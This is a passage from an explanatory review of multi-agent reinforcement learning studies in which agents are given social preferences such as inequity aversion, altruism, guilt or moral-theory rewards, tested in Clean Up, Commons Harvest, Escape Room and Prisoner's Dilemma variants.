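To test why the penalties work, Hughes and colleagues also delayed them, and the benefit disappeared in both games. This supports their explanation that the penalties help with assigning credit. Stripping a patch puts the agent ahead at once but does its damage much later, so an immediate penalty for inequality gives the agent an early signal of that damage.

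Most of the group must therefore be averse in Clean Up, but only one agent in Commons Harvest. The difference comes from exploitation. Selfish agents in Clean Up can eat while the guilty ones clean, and they have no incentive to stop. The team concedes that its guilty agents are quite exploitable. The envious agent in Commons Harvest is better protected because its fines change which actions are rewarding for the others.

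Envy has its own drawback, because an agent can satisfy it by making others worse off. In another test, two agents were placed in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the uneaten apples from the richer agent's room, without getting any of them. Envious agents pressed the button, which improved equality but left nobody better off.

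Permanent differences between agents make this worse. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten independent DQN agents in a version of Commons Harvest where half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind even when they behaved just like the others. With inequity aversion, their penalties were so large that they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. With social value orientation, they targeted the high earners with the beam, because removing them reduced the gap.

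Demir and colleagues fixed this by rescaling each agent's running sum to the range between its lowest and highest values so far. An agent doing as well as it can at 0.5 per apple then counts as level with one doing as well as it can at 1.5. Both types became more cooperative, and the targeted attacks stopped. Rescaling this way is a moral choice, however, because it means treating the difference in reward per apple as legitimate and judging only what each agent does within it. The researchers also set the social weights by hand and allowed larger ones for agents with more influence on the environment.

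### Do mixed populations do better?

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode, so each agent had to cope with changing partners, whereas Hughes and colleagues kept the same five agents together. In some populations, all agents had the same target angle of 0° (selfish), 45° (equal shares) or 90° (everything to the others). In others, the targets varied around an average. The games were Clean Up and a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches.

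| Target angles | Commons Harvest: collective return | Commons Harvest: equality | Clean Up: collective return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists had high totals but very unequal shares. Most of these agents specialized in supporting the group, while a few ate the apples and got nearly all the rewards, even though their own target was for the others to have them. Populations with a 45° target had low totals, especially in Clean Up, where they earned almost nothing. One likely reason is that equal rewards meet that target whether they are low or high.

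Mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided both problems. Mixed populations overall also had higher median returns than uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in Commons Harvest and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Clean Up.

It is less clear that the mixing itself was responsible. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so their best mixed populations differ from the pure altruists in both average target and variety. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations earned only slightly more than the uniform ones, and the difference in Commons Harvest was small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations with a high average target, the more varied ones had a slightly higher median return in Commons Harvest, but the researchers found no significant effect in Clean Up. The results are better evidence for strong but incomplete altruism than for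 diversity itself.

The targets did affect how agents behaved within a population. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population for each game and watched 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets left more of the last apples uneaten, stayed farther from the others and cleaned more of the river. They also went to clean while apples were still in view, whereas more selfish agents tended to wait until no apples were left. Overall, agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

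### Combining altruism with fairness

The trouble with pure altruists suggests rewarding both a higher income for others and an even distribution. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a manuscript that appeared online only in July 2026, do this with a formula from economics. For two agents it is

utility = (k × own^ρ + (1 − k) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

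The weight k sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. With ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, the formula gives unequal outcomes a lower value, and for very large negative ρ the value depends only on the worse-off agent.

Suppose k = 0.3 and there are 20 apples to divide. With ρ = 1, an equal split is worth 10 to the agent and giving the other agent all 20 is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the agent does best by keeping nothing, like the altruists above. With ρ = 0.2, the equal split is still worth 10, but giving everything away is worth 0.7⁵ × 20, or about 3.4, and keeping everything is worth about 0.05.

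The method also changes the period over which agents compare rewards. Wei and colleagues apply their formula to returns, the rewards that each agent collects later in the episode, so cleaning the river gets credit for the apples that the other agent eats afterwards. A running sum of past rewards does not change when an agent cleans, because the apples have not grown yet.

They tested two agents in a hard version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both new agents learned to clean regularly in nine of ten runs. This happened in two of ten runs with inequity aversion, and in none with selfish agents or agents that maximized the average reward. The new agents together collected 0.31 apples per step, against 0.14 with inequity aversion, 0.18 with the average reward and 0.12 for selfish agents. The advantage was smaller in the normal version of Clean Up, where both agents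 cleaned in six of ten runs, against three with inequity aversion.

The researchers varied one setting at a time, which let them separate the effects of the two parts of the preference. Lowering k led to more cleaning, but at very low values the rewards and the work became very unequal. Lowering ρ made the rewards and the work more equal and hardly changed the total amount of cleaning. In Commons Harvest, two agents collected 0.72 per step with the combined preference and 0.43 with inequity aversion, but this comparison used a single random seed. Altruism had most of the effect in this game. In groups of five, even an extreme fairness setting did not fully prevent overharvesting.

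The tests don't resolve the problem of exploitation, because both agents always had the same preference. Wei and colleagues also note that their agents rarely punish free riders, so these agents lack the defense that envious agents have. The comparisons used groups of two, so they don't show how well the method would work in larger groups.

### Choosing the weights

All these results depend on parameters that a designer chose. Hughes and colleagues searched for values of α and β. McKee and colleagues tried several weights on altruistic populations and kept those with the highest collective return. Wei and colleagues used a different ρ for each game. In each case, a designer who could see the whole group ran the game many times and decided which outcome was best.

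Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, replaced the search with evolution. They used a small neural network, whose settings mutated over time, to turn the running sums of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism would not develop if each agent carried its own reward network and met partners at random, because selfish agents would benefit from the altruists' efforts. Wang and colleagues therefore gave all five players in an episode the same reward network but different policies. They selected policies by individual return and reward networks by the group's total return. This resolved the dilemmas without hand-set preference weights, but the designer still made a moral choice, because selecting on the total favors productive groups regardless of how they share.

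Designers can also estimate an agent's altruism weight from its behavior. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model each agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average of the others' rewards. At λ = −1, harming others counts as much as helping oneself, and at λ = 1, the agent has equal concern for itself and others. Behavior in a single group is ambiguous because an agent might help a partner out of altruism or because it likes the task. Observing agents in several groups can separate these motives, and a designer can then train new agents at any chosen level of altruism.

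Mehta and Shah based the guilt weight in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (August 2026) on data on human guilt. In an existing experiment, 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too, and rated their happiness every few rounds. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had. They used the difference, 1.118, as the weight.

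They then trained two independent PPO agents that took turns choosing for both. An agent that picked the lottery paid a penalty if its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff:

penalty = guilt weight × shortfall

If the lottery pays 30 or 10 with equal probability and the partner gets 10, the shortfall is 10 and the penalty is 11.18. The table shows how often the agents chose the safe option.

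| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 45.9% |
| People in the experiment | 48.4% |

The agents with the human-derived weight came closest to the human rate. Mehta and Shah conclude that a measured weight can replace some of the usual tuning, but the evidence is thin. Their estimate did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.44), and its standard error was 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a strongly negative weight to one more than ten times the estimate. The experiment included brain scans, but the calculation did not use them. The units also do not match, because the estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the penalty multiplies points of payoff. Each version of the agents had only one training run, so it is hard to say whether the difference in results between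 weights of 1 and 1.118 is real.

Even with a precise estimate, a designer would still have to decide which agents to prefer. The selfish agents had the highest combined return, 22.7 against 18.4 for those with the human-derived weight, although guilt penalties probably account for part of that gap. Preferring the agents with the human-derived weight means treating average human behavior as the standard, and the people in this experiment chose the lottery for their partners slightly more than half the time.

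## Caring about others without seeing their rewards

The social preferences described so far all depend on the other agents' rewards. These are rarely available outside a simulator, and a machine's owner may want to keep them private. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025) gives the example of a smart electricity grid where each consumer balances the cost of power against comfort. Each consumer's reward contains private information about their comfort, and their policy reveals their daily routines.

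In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues proposed a way for agents to have social preferences without seeing each other's rewards. An agent watches what happens to another agent and estimates the reward it would itself have received in the other's place. They call this self-reference.

### Estimating another agent's reward

Suppose A sees B eat an apple. A does not receive B's reward, but it has eaten apples itself and earned 1 for each. A therefore trains a neural network, its reward model f, to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then runs the same network on B's experience:

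estimated reward of B = f(B's observation, B's action, B's next observation)

This is possible because the games center each observation on the agent that receives it, so an apple one step ahead looks the same to A and B. If both agents earn the same rewards for the same events, the result approximates B's actual reward.

A keeps a running sum of these estimates for each other agent, with the same gradual forgetting as before, and puts the sums into an unchanged social preference formula. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the reward model learns. A also stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training on them. Without this store, an agent that had settled into cleaning the river would soon have no recent examples of apple rewards, and its model would stop recognizing them.

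The estimates can enter the learning process in two places. One version, Self-Referenced Reward, adds the social term to A's reward, so A's critic learns to predict it too. The other, Self-Referenced Advantage, leaves the reward and the critic alone and changes only the weight that PPO gives to each action. For each other agent, A calculates how much better a step went than A's own critic predicted:

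score of B = estimated reward + γ × value of B's next observation − value of B's present observation

Later scores also count, at a discount. With a prosocial preference, A then replaces its advantage with

own advantage + α × average score of the others

Suppose A eats the last apple of a patch, and its own advantage is +0.5. B's next observation shows a bare patch, to which A's critic assigns a lower value, so B's score is −0.4. With α = 2, the total is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and training makes A less likely to eat the last apple. The researchers put the scores on a common scale before adding them. A theoretical drawback of this version is that the agent does not maximize any fixed objective.

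### The agent that has just cleaned the river

A running sum covers only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river in Clean Up looks worse off than its expected future rewards justify. An inequity-averse agent that has been eating then appears far ahead, and it can reduce its penalty by stopping, even though this helps nobody.

Mohamed and colleagues correct for this with a look-ahead term. A runs its critic on B's next observation and adds the predicted return to B's running sum:

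outcome of B = running sum + w × γ × predicted return, where w = (1 − γ) / (1 − γλ)

The weight w puts the two quantities on the same scale. With γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.975, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a running sum of 40 and a return of 100, so w is 0.4.

Suppose A has picked its corner of the field bare and has a running sum of 3, while B has been cleaning and has 0, so A seems to be ahead by 3. If A's critic predicts a return of 4 from A's position and 10 from B's, where apples are about to grow, the look-ahead adds about 1.6 to A's outcome and 4 to B's. This reduces A's lead to 0.6 and weakens its reason to stop eating.

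### Escape Room and the training setup

The researchers tested the method in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a simpler game, Escape Room. At each step of Escape Room, every agent chooses to stay, go to the lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. If at least half of the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent at the door gets a reward of 10. An episode lasts at most five steps. With five agents, three have to pull the lever, so the best possible total reward is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

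The agents at the lever end the episode with −1, whereas they would get 0 if nobody moved. The game therefore requires a sacrifice that brings the agent nothing in return within a single episode. If the agents took turns over many episodes, each would average 17 / 5 = 3.4.

The game comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). In their version, any agent that had changed position also received a penalty of 1 when an attempt failed. Independent learners either stayed in place or went straight to the door. Yang and colleagues solved the game with agents that learned to give each other rewards. Each agent worked out how the rewards it gave would change the others' learning and, through that, its own reward. Groups of two and three came close to the best totals of 9 and 8, but even the fully decentralized version required each agent to have access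 to the others' rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues trained independent PPO agents, each with its own actor, critic and reward model. Training lasted 500,000 steps in Escape Room and 5 million in the other two games. They tuned the settings on three random seeds, then used those settings to train new agents on eight other seeds. For comparison, they also trained plain PPO agents and agents that read the others' true rewards. In these main tests, every agent could see the whole map.

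### Results in the three games

The table compares plain PPO with two social preferences, each tested with true rewards and with the version of self-reference that suited it best. Escape Room and Clean Up each had five agents, and Commons Harvest had seven.

| Agents | Escape Room: collective return | Clean Up: collective return | Clean Up: Nash welfare | Commons Harvest: collective return | Commons Harvest: Nash welfare |
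|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.3 | 248 | 37 | 211 | 30 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 70 | 657 | 6 |
| Prosocial, estimates in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 214 | 416 | 36 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 178 | −1,935 | 0.2 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 270 | 271 | 15 |

In Escape Room, agents that estimated others' rewards did about as well as agents that saw the true rewards. An agent that has reached the open door has learned that this gives a reward of 10, so it can recognize the benefit when another agent does the same. Social value orientation worked less well with estimates. It also counts the agent's own reward, and the selected settings did not give others' rewards enough weight to reliably outweigh the penalty for pulling the lever.

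In Clean Up, the prosocial agents with true rewards are the group from the earlier example that had a high total but left its poorest member with nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards harvested about 12% less, but their poorest agent earned 252. Their two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, while an even split would have given them 40%. Their returns were nearly equal, so their Nash welfare of 270 is almost the same as their average return.

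These agents also outperformed the inequity-averse agents with true rewards, probably because of the look-ahead, which the agents with true rewards lacked in this comparison. Adding it roughly doubled the harvest of the agents with estimated rewards, so without it they would have produced less than the agents with true rewards. The comparison therefore does not show that estimated rewards work better than true ones.

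Commons Harvest was the hardest game for self-reference. Prosocial agents with estimated rewards doubled the return of plain PPO and ate their apples later, at step 195 on average instead of 46. With true rewards, the prosocial group's total return was even higher, at 657, but one agent took about 560 of it. Inequity aversion with true rewards led agents to stop harvesting or fire at one another, which explains the large negative total. The reward model was less reliable in this game. It used image features that the policy network had learned for choosing actions, and the beam's penalty of 50 dominated its training.

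Nash welfare is a poor measure of concern for others in Commons Harvest. A control group scored 42, more than any group in the table, although its agents only rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else's.

### Sharing the cost of the lever

Every group that learned to escape reliably left the same agents at the lever in episode after episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent keep a long-run average of every agent's estimated return per episode. An agent whose average is higher than the others' discounts its own gains. The researchers applied this discount only after some agent had begun to earn a reasonable amount, because discounting the first successful agent's gains from the start had prevented any cooperation.

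With the ledger, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever on all eight seeds. The lowest average return rose from −1 to about 1.3, and the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1. The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently, the probability that exactly three pull is

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18

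which matches the observed rate. In the other episodes, too few agents pulled to open the door, or more paid than necessary. The agents had learned to share the cost over time, but not to take turns. Replacing the private ledgers with a single accurate one hardly changed the total in a related test with prosocial agents, so better information about past returns was not enough. The agents still lacked a way to agree on who should pull next.

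### Where self-reference failed

The look-ahead helped inequity-averse agents in Clean Up, but it hurt them when each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window around itself. With the look-ahead, agents without memory earned nothing, and agents with memory collected only about 400 apples. Their reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead failed because it relied on the critic's predictions for parts of the map that the critic had never learned to judge from that viewpoint. Agents with true rewards collected 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it.

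Prosocial agents that used their estimates in the policy update did much better, collecting about 1,280 apples without memory and 1,725 with it. Prosocial agents with memory and access to true rewards collected 2,196, but again left their poorest member with nothing.

Larger groups created a different problem for the policy-update version. It averages the scores of all other agents, so each one counts for half in a group of three but only an eleventh in a group of twelve. In Escape Room, prosocial agents achieved at least two-thirds of the best total in groups of up to ten and nothing in a group of twelve. Inequity aversion in the reward still reached the best total with twelve agents, but it collapsed in Commons Harvest with nine agents, as did nearly all the other social preferences.

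The method also assumes that A and B earn the same rewards for the same events. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Groups with estimates still divided the returns more evenly than groups with true rewards. With inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent earned 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards. But no group took the difference in apple value into account. The two agents whose apples were worth more ate about as many as the others and got about twice the return.

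This test provides little evidence about the risk of misjudging others, because even agents that could see the difference did not act on it. The earlier example of B with a broken picking arm would be a harder case. A's reward model would correctly register that B had eaten nothing. But with the look-ahead, A's critic would value B's place beside a full tree as if B could pick the apples, so A could conclude that B needed no help.

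### What the agents still share

The training is only partly decentralized, because each agent receives the others' observations and actions, which are much of what a centralized critic would use. After training, each agent acts only on its own observation.

Mohamed and colleagues argue that their agents need only information they could get by watching. That is reasonable when every agent sees the whole map, because agent A can then reconstruct agent B's view. When each agent sees only part of the map, B may see places that A cannot, so B would have to transmit its observations. Two competing car manufacturers could then have to share camera feeds, which they may find no more acceptable than sharing rewards.

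The researchers also needed access to every agent's reward. They chose the social weights for each game by ranking candidate settings on collective return and Nash welfare, which are both calculated from all the agents' rewards. A group of agents with truly private rewards could not tune its weights this way.

### Exchanging suggestions instead of rewards

The Suggestion Sharing method by Jin and colleagues lets agents keep their rewards private and tell each other what they would like the others to do. Each agent learns its own policy and a suggested policy for each neighbor. It chooses suggestions that would raise its own return, but is penalized if they are far from what the neighbor does. It is also penalized if its own policy is far from what its neighbors suggest.

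A two-agent version of one of their games, in which predators chase a prey, shows why this can help. The payoffs are those of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with 4 subtracted: −1 each if both approach the prey, −3 each if neither does, and −4 for a lone pursuer while the other gets 0. B's cooperation therefore still costs B 1 and brings A 3. Let q be the probability that B cooperates and s the probability that A suggests. In a simplified version of the method, A adjusts s to maximize

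3s − k(s − q)²

and B adjusts q to maximize

−q − k(q − s)²

where k is the strength of the penalty. The slope of A's objective is 3 − 2k(s − q), and the slope of B's is −1 + 2k(s − q). With k = 10 and equal learning rates, the gap between s and q settles at 0.1. Both slopes are then +1, so the suggestion and B's cooperation rise together. Once s reaches its maximum of 1, q settles at 0.95.

B never sees A's reward, but A's suggestion influences B more when A has more to gain. If B's cooperation brought A only 0.5, both slopes would settle at −0.25, and B would learn to defect. In this simple case, B cooperates when A gains more than B loses, which is also when cooperation raises the group's total reward. This requires a strong enough penalty, because with k below 0.5, B would defect even if A always suggested cooperation.

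The full method uses PPO and applies the penalty only where an update would increase the disagreement. Jin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the group's return that becomes tighter as the suggestions approach the actual policies. They tested the method in small versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, a navigation task, and the predator game with eight agents. They compared it with five other methods, including sharing policy parameters, training a central critic on the sum of all rewards, and giving agents a hand-written moral reward for acts such as cleaning.

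Over five runs per task, Suggestion Sharing did about as well as the alternatives or better, although the moral reward did best in one case. In the two-agent predator game, the rate of mutual cooperation approached 1. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the penalties for disagreement. They compared the methods by average return, which does not show whether the agents shared the work and the rewards fairly.

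Unlike self-reference, Suggestion Sharing does not require agents to value the same things. B, with its broken arm, could suggest that A hand over an apple even if A had never experienced a similar need. But the method assumes that agents make truthful suggestions. An agent could urge everyone else to cooperate while ignoring their suggestions. In the two-predator game, it would then get close to 0 while its partner got close to −4. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and propose reputation systems as a possible remedy.

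Agents also share more than the method's name implies, since each sends its neighbors its own action probabilities for the states it has visited, along with its suggestions. Each agent needs one policy network for itself and one for every other agent, so the total number of networks grows with the square of the group size. Communicating with fewer neighbors reduced the overhead with little loss of performance, but halving how often agents communicated lowered performance more.

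### Does a hidden reward stay private?

Not sharing a reward does not necessarily keep it secret. In the main experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, all agents earned the same rewards for the same events and could predict one another's rewards almost perfectly. If agent B's values differ from agent A's, A's model does not reveal them, but A also knows less about what is good for B. In Suggestion Sharing, every suggestion discloses something about the sender's interests, and Jin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

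Cryptographic techniques can protect some of the messages agents exchange. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) designed agents that encourage cooperation by exchanging reward tokens and agree on the tokens' value without a central authority. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes how each agent splits its proposed value into parts that add up to it and exchanges these parts with its neighbors. The agents can then work out a common value without sending their proposals whole.

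Behavior is harder to hide than messages. Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) note in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* that an observer can infer something about an agent's reward from the states it visits and the actions it takes. They therefore add random noise to the reward function before computing a policy from it, so that an observer of the policy can learn only about the noisy version. They measure privacy with a number ε, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 1.3, changing one entry of the reward function by up to a set amount can make any observation at most about 3.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. In their simulations, this level of privacy reduced the total reward by as little as 5% on average. They used known reward functions and exact planning, not deep reinforcement learning.

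Adding noise during learning may not keep an agent's rewards private. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) trained agents with added noise in 24 small grid mazes, using several algorithms, including DQN and PPO. They tried to reconstruct the original rewards from the finished policies. The reconstruction error did not depend on the nominal level of privacy, so stronger privacy settings did not hide the rewards any better.

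## Utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A designer can reward an agent for following a moral rule, regardless of what the other agents earn. One such rule is never to defect on someone who has just cooperated, and checking it requires only the other agent's last move. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compared rewards for following rules with rewards for good outcomes. It defined one simple reward for each of several moral theories and trained agents with different rewards against each other in pairs. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), by the same researchers, put such agents into populations of 16 and let them choose whom to play.

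### Moral theories as reward formulas

The rewards draw on three traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total welfare it produces. Duty-based (deontological) ethics, whose best-known defender is Immanuel Kant, judges an act by whether it respects a norm. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character traits such as fairness or kindness.

| Agent | Reward in each round | What it must know about the opponent |
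|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + opponent's payoff | Payoff |
| Duty-based | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Previous move |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs) / (sum of the payoffs) | Payoff |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Nothing |
| Mixed virtue | β × equality reward + (1 − β) × (1 for cooperating, otherwise 0) | Payoff |

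The duty is a norm of conditional cooperation. The equality formula is a two-agent variant of the Gini coefficient, scaled so that the reward is 0 if one agent gets everything. The researchers chose the value 5 because it is close to the highest payoff in their games and so gives a strong signal. For the mixed agent they mostly used β = 0.5, which weights equality and kindness the same.

These rewards replace the game's payoffs instead of adding to them. A kind agent gets no reward for its own payoff, so it has no self-interest that could conflict with its kindness. The conflict in these experiments is between agents, especially between moral agents and selfish ones that learn from the game's payoffs.

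### Rewards for each outcome

In the pair experiments, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma received 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 1. The payoffs for mutual defection and for cooperating with a defector are each one point higher than in the version used so far. The table lists each agent's reward for every outcome, with β = 0.5 for the mixed agent.

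| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the opponent cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Duty-based, after the opponent cooperated | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Duty-based, after the opponent defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed virtue | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

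The utilitarian agent gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. It gets 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 4 against a defector. Its reward is the prosocial reward described earlier with a weight of 1 on the other's payoff, so the agent is just as easy to exploit. The kind agent always gains 5 by cooperating, so it is easy to exploit too.

An equality agent does best by matching its opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the expected rewards are

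cooperating: q + 0.4(1 − q)

defecting: 0.4q + (1 − q)

Cooperating is better only if q is above 0.5. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation both earn the full reward of 1, although each player's payoff is 2 under mutual defection and 3 under mutual cooperation. Two equality agents therefore have the same two equilibria as two inequity-averse agents.

The duty-based agent follows a norm against defecting on an opponent that has just cooperated, and loses 5 each time it breaks it. If the opponent has just defected, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, so the norm leaves the choice open. Considering future rewards does not break the tie, because the agent can avoid every later penalty by cooperating, so its best possible return is 0 either way.

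Against a defector, the mixed agent earns 1 − 0.6β by cooperating and β by defecting, so cooperating is better when β is below 0.625. With equal weights (β = 0.5), the agent therefore cooperates, as it would if it were rewarded only for kindness.

### Pairs of agents in three games

The pair experiments used tabular Q-learning, not deep reinforcement learning. Each agent saw only the two moves of the previous round, so its table needed just eight estimates, one for each of two actions in four possible situations. Each pair played 10,000 rounds. The agents began by moving at random, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero. The researchers tested all 21 pairings of the five moral types and the selfish one, with 100 runs for each pairing in each game, and recorded the moves in the last round.

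| Pairing in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Result |
|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | Mutual defection in every run |
| Selfish and equality | Mutual defection in every run |
| Selfish and utilitarian, duty-based, kind or mixed | The selfish agent exploits the other in every run |
| Any two of the utilitarian, duty-based, kind and mixed types | Mutual cooperation in every run |
| Two equality agents | Mutual defection in half of the runs |
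| Equality and utilitarian, duty-based, kind or mixed | The equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

The utilitarian, duty-based, kind and mixed agents cooperated with everyone, including selfish agents that always defected. In those pairings, the cooperating agent got 1 per round and the selfish one got 4. Their total of 5 is higher than the combined 4 that two selfish agents get, so cooperating was the better choice by the utilitarian standard.

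Equality agents protected themselves better, but they sometimes exploited cooperative partners, which earned them only 0.4 under their own reward function when cooperating would have earned 1. Tennant and colleagues found that, in their last 20 moves against utilitarian agents, equality agents alternated between cooperation and defection in 11% of runs and always defected in 9%. When the researchers extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agents learned to cooperate in every run.

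The formula may explain why the agent learned so slowly. While the opponent still moves at random, cooperating and defecting both give an average reward of 0.7, so the agent can't tell from the early rounds which is better. A kind agent gets a clear signal from its first move. As a result, the agents that aimed at equality achieved less equality in 10,000 rounds than the other moral agents did.

The other two games each remove one of the two motives for defecting. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 2. Greed is still a motive, but fear that the other player will defect is not, because cooperating alone is better than mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector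 gets 4 and the cooperator 1, so fear is the only motive left.

The utilitarian, duty-based, kind and mixed agents again never exploited anyone. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, selfish agents cooperated with them in just over 40% of runs and exploited them in 56–57%. In the Stag Hunt, selfish agents cooperated with them in more than 55% of runs and exploited them in at most 43%. Tennant and colleagues attribute the improvement over the Prisoner's Dilemma to the fact that each of these games lacks one of its two motives to defect.

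Unfinished learning probably explains part of this result. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and the reverse in the Stag Hunt. Yet in a large share of the runs, it cooperated in the Volunteer's Dilemma and exploited its partner in the Stag Hunt. In both games, each action earns 3 on average against a random opponent, so selfish agents also began without a useful signal about which to choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 3 and cooperating 2 from the start. When paired with a fixed program that always cooperated, the selfish agent learned to exploit it in the Volunteer's Dilemma and to cooperate with it in the Stag Hunt, the higher-scoring choice in each case.

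Tests against other fixed programs show how well each moral type defends itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always defected exploited utilitarian, kind and mixed agents in every run, but never exploited equality agents. Duty-based agents defected back in half of the runs, as expected of agents that are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after an opponent defects. Selfish learners, however, exploited duty-based agents in every run. The formula alone does not explain this difference, which must come from the course of training, because a selfish opponent that has settled on defection leaves duty-based agents just as indifferent.

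Combining virtues did not protect the mixed agent better from exploitation. With equal weights, it behaved like a purely kind agent. Tennant and colleagues found that it stopped being easy to exploit only when β was above 0.8, where it behaved like a pure equality agent. The formula gives a lower threshold of 0.625. One likely reason for the gap is that cooperating earns more than defecting against a random opponent at every β below 1, so the agent first learns to cooperate and then has to unlearn it.

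Agents rewarded for following rules also depended less on the training schedule. With a constant 5% of random moves instead of a long period of exploration, pairs of utilitarian agents ended in mutual cooperation in only about a quarter of the runs, because they settled early on whatever seemed to work. Pairs of duty-based or kind agents still learned to cooperate. A utilitarian agent has to learn how its actions affect both players' payoffs, which also depend on the opponent's move, whereas a kind agent only has to learn that cooperating earns a reward of 5.

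### Populations in which agents choose their partners

An agent that can choose its partner may be able to avoid exploiters. Tennant and colleagues took partner selection from earlier work, where it led even purely selfish agents to cooperate. A selfish agent prefers to play with cooperators, so each agent has an incentive to cooperate to attract partners.

In their 2024 experiments, 16 agents learned independently, each with one deep Q-network for choosing a partner and another for choosing a move. In every episode, each agent looked at the last move of each of the other 15, picked one agent and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. The chosen agent could not refuse, so every episode had 16 games, and agents picked more often played more games. The researchers trained each population for 30,000 episodes and repeated the training 20 times.

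The payoffs were those used in the earlier sections, so an exploited cooperator got nothing. This changes some of the moral rewards. Cooperating now adds 2 to the utilitarian reward instead of 1, and the equality reward falls to 0 when one player exploits the other. The mixed agent did not take part. The researchers added four antisocial types, which earn the opposite rewards:

- The anti-utilitarian agent earns minus the sum of the payoffs.
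- The malicious duty-based agent earns 5 for defecting on an opponent whose last move was to cooperate.
- The inequality agent earns more the further apart the payoffs are.
- The aggressive agent earns 5 for every defection.

Including the selfish type, there were nine agent types and nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

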